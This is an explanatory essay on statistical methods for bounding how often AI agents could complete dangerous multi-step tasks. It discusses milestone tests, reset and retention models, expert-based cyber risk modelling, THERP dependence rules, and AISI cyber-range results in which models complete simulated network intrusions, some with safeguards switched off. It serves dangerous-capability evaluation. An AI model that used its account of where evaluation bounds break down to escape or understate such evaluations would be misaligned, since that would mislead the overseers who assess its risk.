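Estimates from task length work only if the agent sometimes succeeds, but on very hard tasks it may never succeed, even on single steps. Phuong and colleagues divided a task called "Implement paper" into four milestones and ran Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra ten times at each milestone, starting from a prepared state. Each model failed all 40 of its unaided runs. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call such a record a "clean sheet."

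Multiplying the observed success rates gives zero, but an agent that passes a milestone 10% of the time will fail ten runs in a row 35% of the time. Phuong and colleagues therefore used their Bayesian calculation, which starts by treating every success rate as equally likely. After ten failures at each milestone, the mean estimated success rate is 1 in 12 for each one and about 1 in 21,000 for all four together. The upper end of their 97.5% interval was below 1 in 2,700, so someone who accepts the starting assumption should be 97.5% sure that the agent's chance of completing the whole task in a single trial is lower than that.

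A bound at 97.5% confidence limits how often an evaluator will wrongly declare an agent safe to 2.5%, without any starting assumption about the agent's success rates. The evaluator finds it by considering all the success rates that would produce forty failures at least 2.5% of the time. If the milestones are equally hard, the highest such rate is 8.8%, because 0.912^40 is about 0.025. An agent with that rate would pass all four milestones about 1 time in 16,600, and no unequal set of rates that meets the same condition gives a higher probability. Both bounds apply to a single trial, but an operator running a campaign can keep trying until the agent succeeds once.

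### Repeated complete trials

For B independent complete trials, the chance of at least one success is again 1 − (1 − P)^B. If P is 1 in 2,700, this is 1% after 27 trials and 31% after 1,000. In *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk*, Brooker objects to scoring agents this way. With a 5% chance of success per try, the chance of at least one success is 72% in 25 tries and 99.4% in 100, though the agent is still useless to someone who needs it to work the first time. But when the task is dangerous and failed attempts have little consequence, the chance of at least one success is the figure that matters.

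The formula overstates the chance of at least one success when P is an average over tasks of different difficulty. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* has an example in which an agent succeeds 20% of the time on three quarters of its tasks and 80% of the time on the rest, or 35% on average. With P = 0.35, the formula gives an 88% chance of at least one success in five attempts at a task. The true figure is 75%, because on a harder task all five attempts fail about a third of the time. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that the formula always overstates this chance when success rates vary across tasks.

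Shared difficulty raises a single run's chance of success above the product of its steps' marginal success rates, but it lowers the chance that a campaign of many attempts succeeds. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) shows that positive dependence also makes joint failure more likely than the product of the failure rates, and a campaign fails only if every attempt fails.

Agents' success rates vary widely between tasks. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B ran each task eight times and succeeded in 34% of runs on average. It completed 14 tasks in all eight runs and 65 tasks in none. If its chance of success had been 34% on every task, it would have failed all eight runs on only about 4% of tasks and almost never succeeded in all eight.

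Repeated attempts at one fixed task may be close to independent. Bay and Yearick analysed records of Meta's Llama-3.2-1B answering 500 maths problems in five separate sessions, with 256 attempts at each problem per session. The model's success rate on a given problem hardly changed between sessions. Differences in difficulty between problems produced a correlation of 0.40 between attempts, and changes between sessions added only about 0.0007. But each attempt was a single answer to the same prompt. Attempts at a long task may be less independent, because a server can stay broken for a day or the agent can keep notes from its last try.

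A few runs per task also reveal little about whether an agent would succeed given many attempts. An agent with a 1 in 500 chance of completing a task on each attempt will fail 16 times in a row 97% of the time, so the task usually looks impossible. Over 1,000 attempts, however, the agent would have an 86% chance of completing it at least once. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) proves that 16 runs per task generally cannot determine the average chance of at least one success in more than 16 attempts, however many tasks the evaluator adds. The paper checks this on public records of 10,000 attempts per problem, covering four combinations of model and problem set. The share of problems still unsolved after 1,000 attempts could vary by a factor of 1.5 for one combination and over 2,600 for another without changing the expected results of 16 runs.

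Forecasts for many more attempts need an assumption about the rare successes that a small sample misses. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates how likely each query is to produce a given behaviour, then extrapolates how the highest of these probabilities rises as the number of queries grows. It used 900 samples to forecast the risk across 90,000, and the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of the misuse cases. The method needs estimates of small probabilities for individual queries, which forty failed runs do not provide.

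### What a failure erases

Step tests can support bounds that are much lower than those from a similar number of complete trials, but only with a model of how the steps combine into a campaign. In the model of Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues, an agent must pass k milestones in order and has B step attempts, each of which is one try at the next milestone. A failure uses up an attempt and may also erase earlier progress. For example, an intruder in a computer network might lose all access after one alarm, while an agent writing software usually keeps the code it has finished.

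Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p and that every failure sends the agent back to the start, a rule called full reset. The agent then has to pass all k milestones in one unbroken run. Such a run has probability p^k and could begin at roughly B different points in the campaign, so the chance of completing the task is about

Bp^k

as long as this number is small.

Under full retention, the agent keeps every milestone it has passed. It needs k successes, but any number of failures can come between them. There are about B^k/k! ways to choose which k of the B attempts succeed, so the chance is about

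(Bp)^k / k!

when B is much larger than k and Bp is well below 1.

A task can also have checkpoints that save progress at only some milestones. With four milestones and a checkpoint after the second, the agent needs two successes in a row to reach the checkpoint and two more in a row, at any later point, to finish. There are about B²/2 ways to place the two pairs, so the chance of finishing is about B²p⁴/2. The table compares the three rules for an agent with p = 0.001 and 100 step attempts.

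| What a failure erases | Formula for four milestones | Chance of completing the task | Effect of doubling the attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All progress | Bp⁴ | 1 in 10 billion | 2 times as likely |
| Progress since the checkpoint | B²p⁴/2 | 1 in 200 million | 4 times as likely |
| No earlier progress | (Bp)⁴/24 | 1 in 240,000 | 16 times as likely |

The last figure is slightly too high, since the exact chance is about 1 in 275,000. An agent with the same skill is nearly 40,000 times as likely to finish if it keeps its progress, because its four rare successes don't have to come in a row.

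### Forty failures and a 1% limit

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues applied this model to the "Implement paper" record to find how many step attempts an agent could make while its chance of completing the task stayed below 1%, at 97.5% confidence. They considered every set of milestone success rates that would produce forty failures at least 2.5% of the time, and used the set that made a campaign most likely to succeed.

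Under full reset, a simple count gives a limit of 169 attempts. A run of four successes in a row could begin at any of the first 166 attempts, and each such run has a probability of at most 1 in 16,600, so these probabilities add up to just under 1%. This limit is lower than necessary, because a run from the first milestone can begin only at the start of the campaign or just after a failure. A computer search that allowed for this raised the limit to 185. At 186 attempts, an agent with an 8.8% chance of success at every milestone would have more than a 1% chance of completing such a run.

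Under full retention, the risk stays below 1% for only ten attempts. An agent with an 8.8% chance at every milestone has a 0.8% chance of at least four successes in ten attempts and a 1.2% chance in 11. Given 185 attempts, it would almost certainly complete the task. Forty failed tests are therefore enough to limit the risk of a 185-attempt campaign to 1% if every failure erases all progress, but they put almost no limit on that risk if progress survives.

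The limit of 185 is for step attempts, and the corresponding limit for complete trials under full reset is 166. The two are close because a trial ends at its first failure, which usually comes at the first milestone. At the 8.8% rate, a trial uses about 1.1 step attempts on average.

Additional tests help much more under full reset. The table gives the number of step attempts allowed if the agent fails every test, with the same four milestones, 1% limit and confidence as before. The full-reset figures come from the simple count.

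| Failed tests at each milestone | Attempts allowed under full reset | Attempts allowed under full retention |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 6 |
| 10 | 169 | 10 |
| 20 | 2,427 | 19 |
| 40 | 37,061 | 37 |

Doubling the number of failed tests roughly halves the highest plausible success rate at each milestone. The chance of four successes in a row then falls about sixteenfold, so under full reset the agent can have many more attempts at the same risk. Under full retention, the risk depends on the number of attempts multiplied by the success rate, so halving the rate allows only about twice as many attempts. To show that a million step attempts carry a risk of at most 1 in 10,000, an evaluator would need about 1,200 failed tests under full reset and about 16 million under full retention.

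Checkpoints also affect which milestones an evaluator should test most. Suppose a checkpoint saves progress after the third of four milestones. With enough attempts, an agent that gets that far will almost certainly pass the last milestone, because it only needs to succeed there once. It must still pass the first three in a single attempt, so nearly all the tests should go to them.

These guarantees apply only if the evaluator fixes the number of tests in advance and the agent fails all of them. If the agent passes even one, the evaluator needs a different calculation.

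### Conditions for the guarantee

The milestones must be the only route to the goal, and often they were not, even in the highly sequential tasks that Højmark and colleagues chose. A failure must also erase as much progress as the model assumes, which an evaluator could misjudge. For example, an intruder that loses access to a network may still have the passwords it found there, so its next attempt would not start from the beginning.

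The other main condition is that the transport assumption must hold throughout the campaign, whatever has happened so far. The agent may change its strategy, use its memory or take advice from a person, but its next attempt must never be more likely to succeed than a test of the same milestone from a prepared state. Learning can easily break this condition. An agent might pass a milestone 2% of the time in fresh tests, but 50% of the time once it has read the error message from a failed attempt.

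It is not enough for the condition to hold on average. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give an example with two steps and a hidden variable that stays the same throughout a campaign. The variable is favourable with probability r. If it is favourable, every attempt succeeds, and otherwise every attempt fails. The variable could be whether the target computer runs an outdated program that makes both steps trivial. An evaluator who tests either step in a fresh campaign each time will measure a success rate of r. Multiplying the two rates gives r², but the agent passes both steps with probability r. If r is 1%, the product is 0.01% and the true rate is 1%. The condition fails after the first success, because the second step is then certain to succeed although its tested rate was 1%.

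If four steps share such a variable, forty failed tests in fresh campaigns would show only that r is probably below 8.8%. The agent's chance of completing the whole task in its first four attempts could then be as high as 8.8%, whereas multiplying the rates would give a limit of 1 in 16,600.

### Testing the parts or the whole

Engineers who test safety software have studied the same problem. Bishop and Povyakalo (2020), in *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand*, considered systems, such as those that shut down a nuclear reactor, whose components may be impractical to test together. They derived limits on the whole system's failure rate from tests in which no component failed. The method allows for any dependence between component failures, since components can share a design fault.

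For a system that fails only when all its components fail, the upper limit on its failure rate is

ln(1/α) / N

where N is the total number of component tests and 1 − α is the confidence level. With 3,000 tests and 95% confidence, the limit is 0.1%, however the engineers divide the tests among the components. Testing the whole system 3,000 times without a failure gives the same limit.

An agent completes the task only if it passes every milestone, just as the system fails only if every component does. If the steps can depend on one another in any way, forty failed step tests give the same limit as forty failed complete trials, which is 9.2% by the formula and 8.8% exactly. Separate step tests may still take less work, since each covers only part of the task, but they do not reduce the limit. The improvement from 8.8% to 1 in 16,600 comes entirely from assuming that earlier successes cannot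 raise the chance of later ones above the tested rates. Without that assumption, an evaluator would need 368 failed tests to show that even one complete trial has a success rate of at most 1%.

All these limits also assume that the tests are independent. Suppose the test computers have a 5% chance of lacking a tool the agent needs, in which case it fails every test. Without this fault, an agent that passes each test 20% of the time would fail forty in a row in only about one in 7,500 evaluations. The possible fault raises that to about 5% of evaluations, twice the 2.5% error rate that 97.5% confidence allows. Running more tests on the same computers would not bring it below 5%.

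*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion about software that passes all its tests. If an assessor gives any weight to the possibility that the results are positively correlated, a long enough series of identical results will undermine confidence in the software, because a common cause becomes a plausible explanation for them. An evaluator can check for missing tools by having a person complete each milestone on the same computers. Dependence between the agent's successes is harder to check, because an evaluator cannot tell from a record with no successes whether they would have clustered.

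## Multiplying stage probabilities in estimates of serious harm

An agent that can complete a dangerous task causes harm only if someone wants the harm and has access to the agent, and the target's defences fail. Risk analysts divide such a chain of events into stages, estimate the probability of each stage and multiply the probabilities together. They can rarely run the whole chain to check the result, and many of the probabilities come from expert judgment rather than tests.

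### From benchmark scores to stage probabilities

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe a method of this kind from SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management. It estimates the yearly harm from one type of event as

actors × attempts per actor × P(an attempt succeeds) × damage per success

Suppose 100 actors each make ten attempts a year, each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, and each success causes $1 million of damage. The expected damage is $5 million a year.

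*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine types of cyberattack, from email fraud by amateurs to espionage by states. It divides each attack into at most 14 stages and includes a stage only if failing it would end the attack. Each stage's probability is conditional on success at the previous stage. Multiplying these probabilities follows the chain rule as long as nobody can pass a stage after failing an earlier one.

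The researchers first estimated every factor for attackers without useful AI, using incident reports, statistics and expert review. To test whether a reviewer would notice mistakes, they deliberately changed three of twelve probabilities before showing them to one expert, who objected to all three.

They then asked experts how AI would change each factor. They chose five tasks of increasing difficulty from Cybench or BountyBench and told the experts to suppose that each in turn was the hardest task an AI system could reliably solve. For each task, the experts estimated how likely attackers with full access to that system would be to pass a given stage. The five estimates link benchmark performance to the probability of passing the stage, so an analyst can look up a value for any model that has a score.

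Experts still have to judge how a benchmark score relates to a stage. Neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, for instance, so they had to guess at it from performance on hacking tasks. Cybench also can no longer distinguish between the strongest models. The best Cybench score that Murray and colleagues used was 55%, but Claude Mythos Preview has since solved the benchmark's challenges on every attempt.

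### Simulating the experts' uncertainty

For each estimate, an expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a level of confidence that the truth lay between them. A program fitted a probability distribution to each set of answers. It then repeatedly drew one value for every factor and multiplied the values together. The spread of the results shows how unsure the experts were about the average harm, not how much the harm would vary from year to year.

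Multiplying the best guesses for each stage would usually underestimate the mean probability of serious harm, because people tend to report the most likely value instead of the mean. If a stage's probability has a Beta(2, 10) distribution, its most likely value is 10% but its mean is 16.7%. For three independent stages like this, multiplying the most likely values gives 0.1%, while multiplying the means gives 0.46%.

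In each draw, the program takes all its values from a single expert. Suppose one expert gives 90% for each of five stages and another gives 50%. Their products are 59% and 3%, which average 31%. Averaging the two experts' estimates at each stage first would give 70% per stage and 17% overall. Shared difficulty has the same effect, but here the stages share an expert's general view of how capable attackers are.

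Nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. Estimates for the other eight scenarios came from five experts simulated with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the ransomware scenario, which the simulated experts also estimated, their stage probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. If three quantities were each 70% lower, their product would be about 1/37 as large.

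The estimated harm was higher with the best AI of late 2025 than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios. Murray and colleagues think it fell in the other two partly because the simulated experts' ranges were often narrower than the original ones and so left out high values that had raised the average. They advise against using the exact figures to make decisions.

### Two routes and a shared factor

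When an attacker can try several routes to the same goal, the analyst needs the probability that at least one works. For two independent routes with success probabilities A and B, this is 1 − (1 − A)(1 − B). But routes are rarely independent if they all depend on the attacker's skill. If trying one route rules out the other, the probability of success is that of the chosen route alone.

Suppose 10% of attackers are skilled and pass any stage 80% of the time, while the other 90% pass any stage 10% of the time. Each of two routes has three stages, and the stages are independent once the attacker's skill is known. A skilled attacker has a 51% chance of completing each route and a 76% chance of completing at least one. For an unskilled attacker, the figures are 0.1% and 0.2%. Averaged over all attackers, the chance of completing at least one route is 0.1 × 76% + 0.9 × 0.2%, or 7.8%.

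| Calculation | One route | At least one of two routes |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the average stage rate of 17%, ignoring skill | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Allow for skill within each route, then treat the routes as independent | 5.2% | 10.1% |
| Allow for skill throughout | 5.2% | 7.8% |

Ignoring skill makes the estimate about eight times too low. Allowing for skill only within each route makes the estimate too high, because an attacker who fails on one route for lack of skill will probably fail on the other too. Routes can also share a stage. If both routes end with the same stage and the attacker gets one try at it, the true figure is 7.1%, because a second route doesn't give a second chance at that stage. Murray and colleagues calculate shared stages once instead of once per route.

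The analysts account for attackers' skill mainly by building separate scenarios for different skill levels. Within a scenario, the same AI capability level affects every stage. The calculations still average out differences between attackers at the same level, as in the first row of the table. They also give zero probability to any route the analysts did not list, which makes the result too low.

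Another simplification is to treat the number of attackers as unrelated to their chance of success, although easier attacks should attract more people. Suppose 100 attempts with a 1% success rate and 300 attempts with a 3% success rate are equally likely. The expected number of successes is 5, but multiplying the average number of attempts by the average success rate gives 4.

### THERP's rules for dependent errors

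Nuclear engineers have long needed to quantify the dependence between human errors, because a serious accident may require several in a row. The 1983 handbook for the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, or THERP, gives simple rules for doing so. The analyst starts with N, the probability that an operator gets an action wrong regardless of what came before. The analyst then chooses one of five levels of dependence, based on how close the action is to the previous one in time, place and function. Each level has a formula for the probability of a second error after a first.

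The table shows these formulas with N at 1%. Its last column applies them to an agent's successes instead of errors on a four-step task. The agent passes the first step 10% of the time and would pass each later step at the same rate if the steps were independent.

| Dependence | Formula | Chance of a second error | Chance of passing all four steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 1% | 1 in 10,000 |
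| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 6% | 1 in 3,300 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 15% | 1 in 840 |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 50.5% | 1 in 60 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 1 in 10 |

Each formula is a weighted average of N and certainty,

a + (1 − a) × N

where the weight a is 0, 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 or 1. When both actions have the same overall error rate N, a is also the correlation between the two errors.

The handbook gave no documented basis for these weights and recommended revising them when data became available. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) reports that engineers have nevertheless used them unchanged for more than four decades. Yang and Park estimated the weight from records of students starting up a simulated reactor, and their estimates ranged from 20% to 100% for the eight pairs of actions they list.

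These estimates are very rough because each comes from only 12 to 16 runs, and both actions failed in just one or two of them. Yang and Park also could not measure N, so they assumed it was 0.1%, a standard value from another method. In one pair, the second action failed in one of the four runs where the first had failed, which gives a weight of 25%. If students get that second action wrong a quarter of the time regardless of the first, the two errors are independent.

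The form of THERP's rules would suit AI agents, but there is little reason to expect the same weights to apply. The choice of dependence level can change the forecast for a four-step task a thousandfold, so a poor guess would make the estimate useless. Lin and colleagues measured correlations for one agent on the same household chores that ranged from below THERP's low level to almost its high level, depending on what counted as a pass.

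The signs of dependence may also differ between people and AI agents. Two copies of one model may make the same mistake even if they work separately, whereas two people who check the same work bring different training to it. Reasoning models could continue a running total accurately right after their own errors, although THERP would treat such consecutive steps as closely related. THERP's formulas also never lower the chance of a second error after a first, so they cannot describe an agent that learns from its first error.

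A newer model of human error, developed by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, may be more useful for agents. In it, the analyst considers how failing one action changes the context of later ones. An agent's context consists of things an evaluator can inspect, such as files, message history and remaining budget. Unlike with a human operator, the evaluator can save that context after an error, correct one part of it and run the agent again many times.

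### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver had listed six stages that Trump would have to survive, and a 50% chance of surviving each gives about 1.6% overall. After Trump did well in the primaries, Yudkowsky's *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* used the forecast to illustrate a general mistake. It argued that a forecaster can make almost anything look improbable, including things that then happen, by listing enough stages and multiplying their probabilities.

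Yudkowsky gave three reasons. First, people fail to condition properly on the earlier stages. To judge the fifth stage, a forecaster has to imagine a world in which Trump has already survived four, and in that world he is probably a stronger candidate than he first seemed. Second, people overlook other ways to reach the outcome, which may not require every listed stage. Third, they prefer middling probabilities. A forecaster who gives no stage more than 80% can't give a ten-stage outcome more than 11%, even if each stage is 98% likely and the outcome is therefore 82% likely.

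Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* checks Silver's later stages against prediction markets. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but the markets gave Trump a 75% chance of the nomination. Using 75% for those two stages in the original calculation would have raised the forecast only from 1.6% to 4.7%, so this error alone doesn't explain why the forecast was so low. The comparison is also a little unfair to Silver, since the markets reflected what people had learned about the race by then. Arbital accepts that a low forecast may have been reasonable in 2015.

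The best defence of decomposition is that the chain rule is exact, so any error must come from the list of stages or the numbers. Kaufman defends decomposition in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, written after Yudkowsky called Kaufman's estimate of whether cryonics would work an "egregious example" of the fallacy. Kaufman agreed that people can misuse the method but still thought it worth using. A forecaster who gives a single overall number can make the same mistakes without anyone seeing them. Arbital could find the weak point in Silver's forecast only because Silver had published a probability for each stage. Murray and colleagues likewise publish their stage estimates so that experts can see where they disagree.

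*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that forecasters can also make the opposite mistake. Listing many routes to an outcome and giving each a modest probability makes almost anything look likely. Ten independent routes at 10% each give a 65% chance that at least one works. If the right figure for each is 2%, the chance is 18%.

Forecasters can check whether they favor middling numbers by splitting a stage in two and estimating each half. If the whole stage has a probability of 50%, two equally hard halves should have about 71% each. A forecaster who gives each half 50% has halved the overall estimate just by adding a stage. Murray and colleagues therefore advise against splitting a stage when the split would add more error than an expert's overall judgment would.

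Measured success rates remove this last problem, because the evaluator counts successes instead of choosing a number that feels reasonable. The other two problems remain, because evaluators can still multiply marginal rates where they need conditional ones, or measure every step on one route while agents succeed by another.

### Complete runs on simulated networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether agents can carry out whole cyberattacks on simulated networks called cyber ranges. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported how many runs completed the whole attack and the average number of steps completed. These figures let us compare actual end-to-end results with those implied by a constant success rate per step.

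If an agent passes each step with probability p and stops at its first failure, the average number of steps it completes is

p × (1 − p^32) / (1 − p)

and its chance of completing all 32 is p^32. The table finds the value of p that matches each measured average and uses it to predict complete runs.

| Model | Average steps | Implied step rate | Predicted complete runs | Measured complete runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
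| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 95.3% | 22% | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 22 | 97.6% | 46% | 3 of 10 |

Both models completed fewer runs than predicted, but ten runs are too few to reject a constant rate. With a true rate of 22%, an agent would fail all ten about 9% of the time, and with 46% it would succeed three times or fewer about 25% of the time. Dividing 22 by 32 and treating the result, 69%, as the step rate gives a much worse forecast, because it counts every step an agent never reached as a failure. Raising that rate to the 32nd power gives a forecast of one success in about 160,000 runs.

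The model of stopping at the first failure doesn't fit these runs well. The range has no penalty for setting off alarms, so an agent may be able to retry a failed step. AISI limited each run to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached the limit. Some runs probably ended because they ran out of tokens, which doesn't show that the agent would have failed the next step.

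Counting failed runs separately from cut-off runs changes the estimate considerably. Mythos Preview's ten runs passed about 220 steps in total, and seven of the runs ended early. If all seven ended in a failed step, the success rate per step is 220/227, or 96.9%, and the predicted completion rate is 37%. If only three failed and the token limit cut off the other four, the success rate per step is 220/223, or 98.7%, and the predicted completion rate without a token limit is 65%. The measured completion rate within the limit is 30% either way.

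An evaluator can't simply leave out the runs that hit the limit, because a budget mainly cuts off slow runs. If all seven runs that ended early had hit the limit, removing them would give Mythos Preview a score of three out of three.

In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed it in 3 of 10. If the success rate is the same at every step, a 60% success rate over 32 steps implies 98.4% per step, compared with 96.3% for a 30% success rate. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a range the earlier version had never solved, in 3 of 10 attempts.

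AISI has since built harder ranges. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, December 1, 2026) describes results on its hardest so far, a simulated company network with stronger security. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished, and *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth. Leaving out that run is reasonable because the interruption didn't depend on how well the agent was doing.

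Twelve successes in 12 runs show, with 95% confidence, that the true success rate is at least 78%. On a task of 32 equally hard steps, that would require a success rate of at least 99.2% per step. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, and such a sudden change is hard to explain if every step has the same success rate. To go from 5% to 95% success over 32 steps, a model's error rate per step would have to fall from 8.9% to 0.16%. It seems more likely that GPT-5.6 Sol could not get past a few hard steps and the newer models could.

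Zero Energy would also have been a hard task to divide into stages in advance, because its designers did not deliberately leave a way in and the models found routes that nobody had planned.

Complete runs are now cheap enough to replace such estimates in some cases. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the median cost of a successful GPT-6.2 Astra run as $168, so 100 runs would cost roughly $17,000. A risk analyst could use the measured success rate instead of multiplying expert estimates for the stages that a range covers. The other stages would still need estimates. AISI notes that ranges such as The Last Ones begin after the attacker has gained access to the network and have no active defenders. AISI also switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the Zero Energy tests, so the analyst would have to estimate how often attackers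 could get around them.
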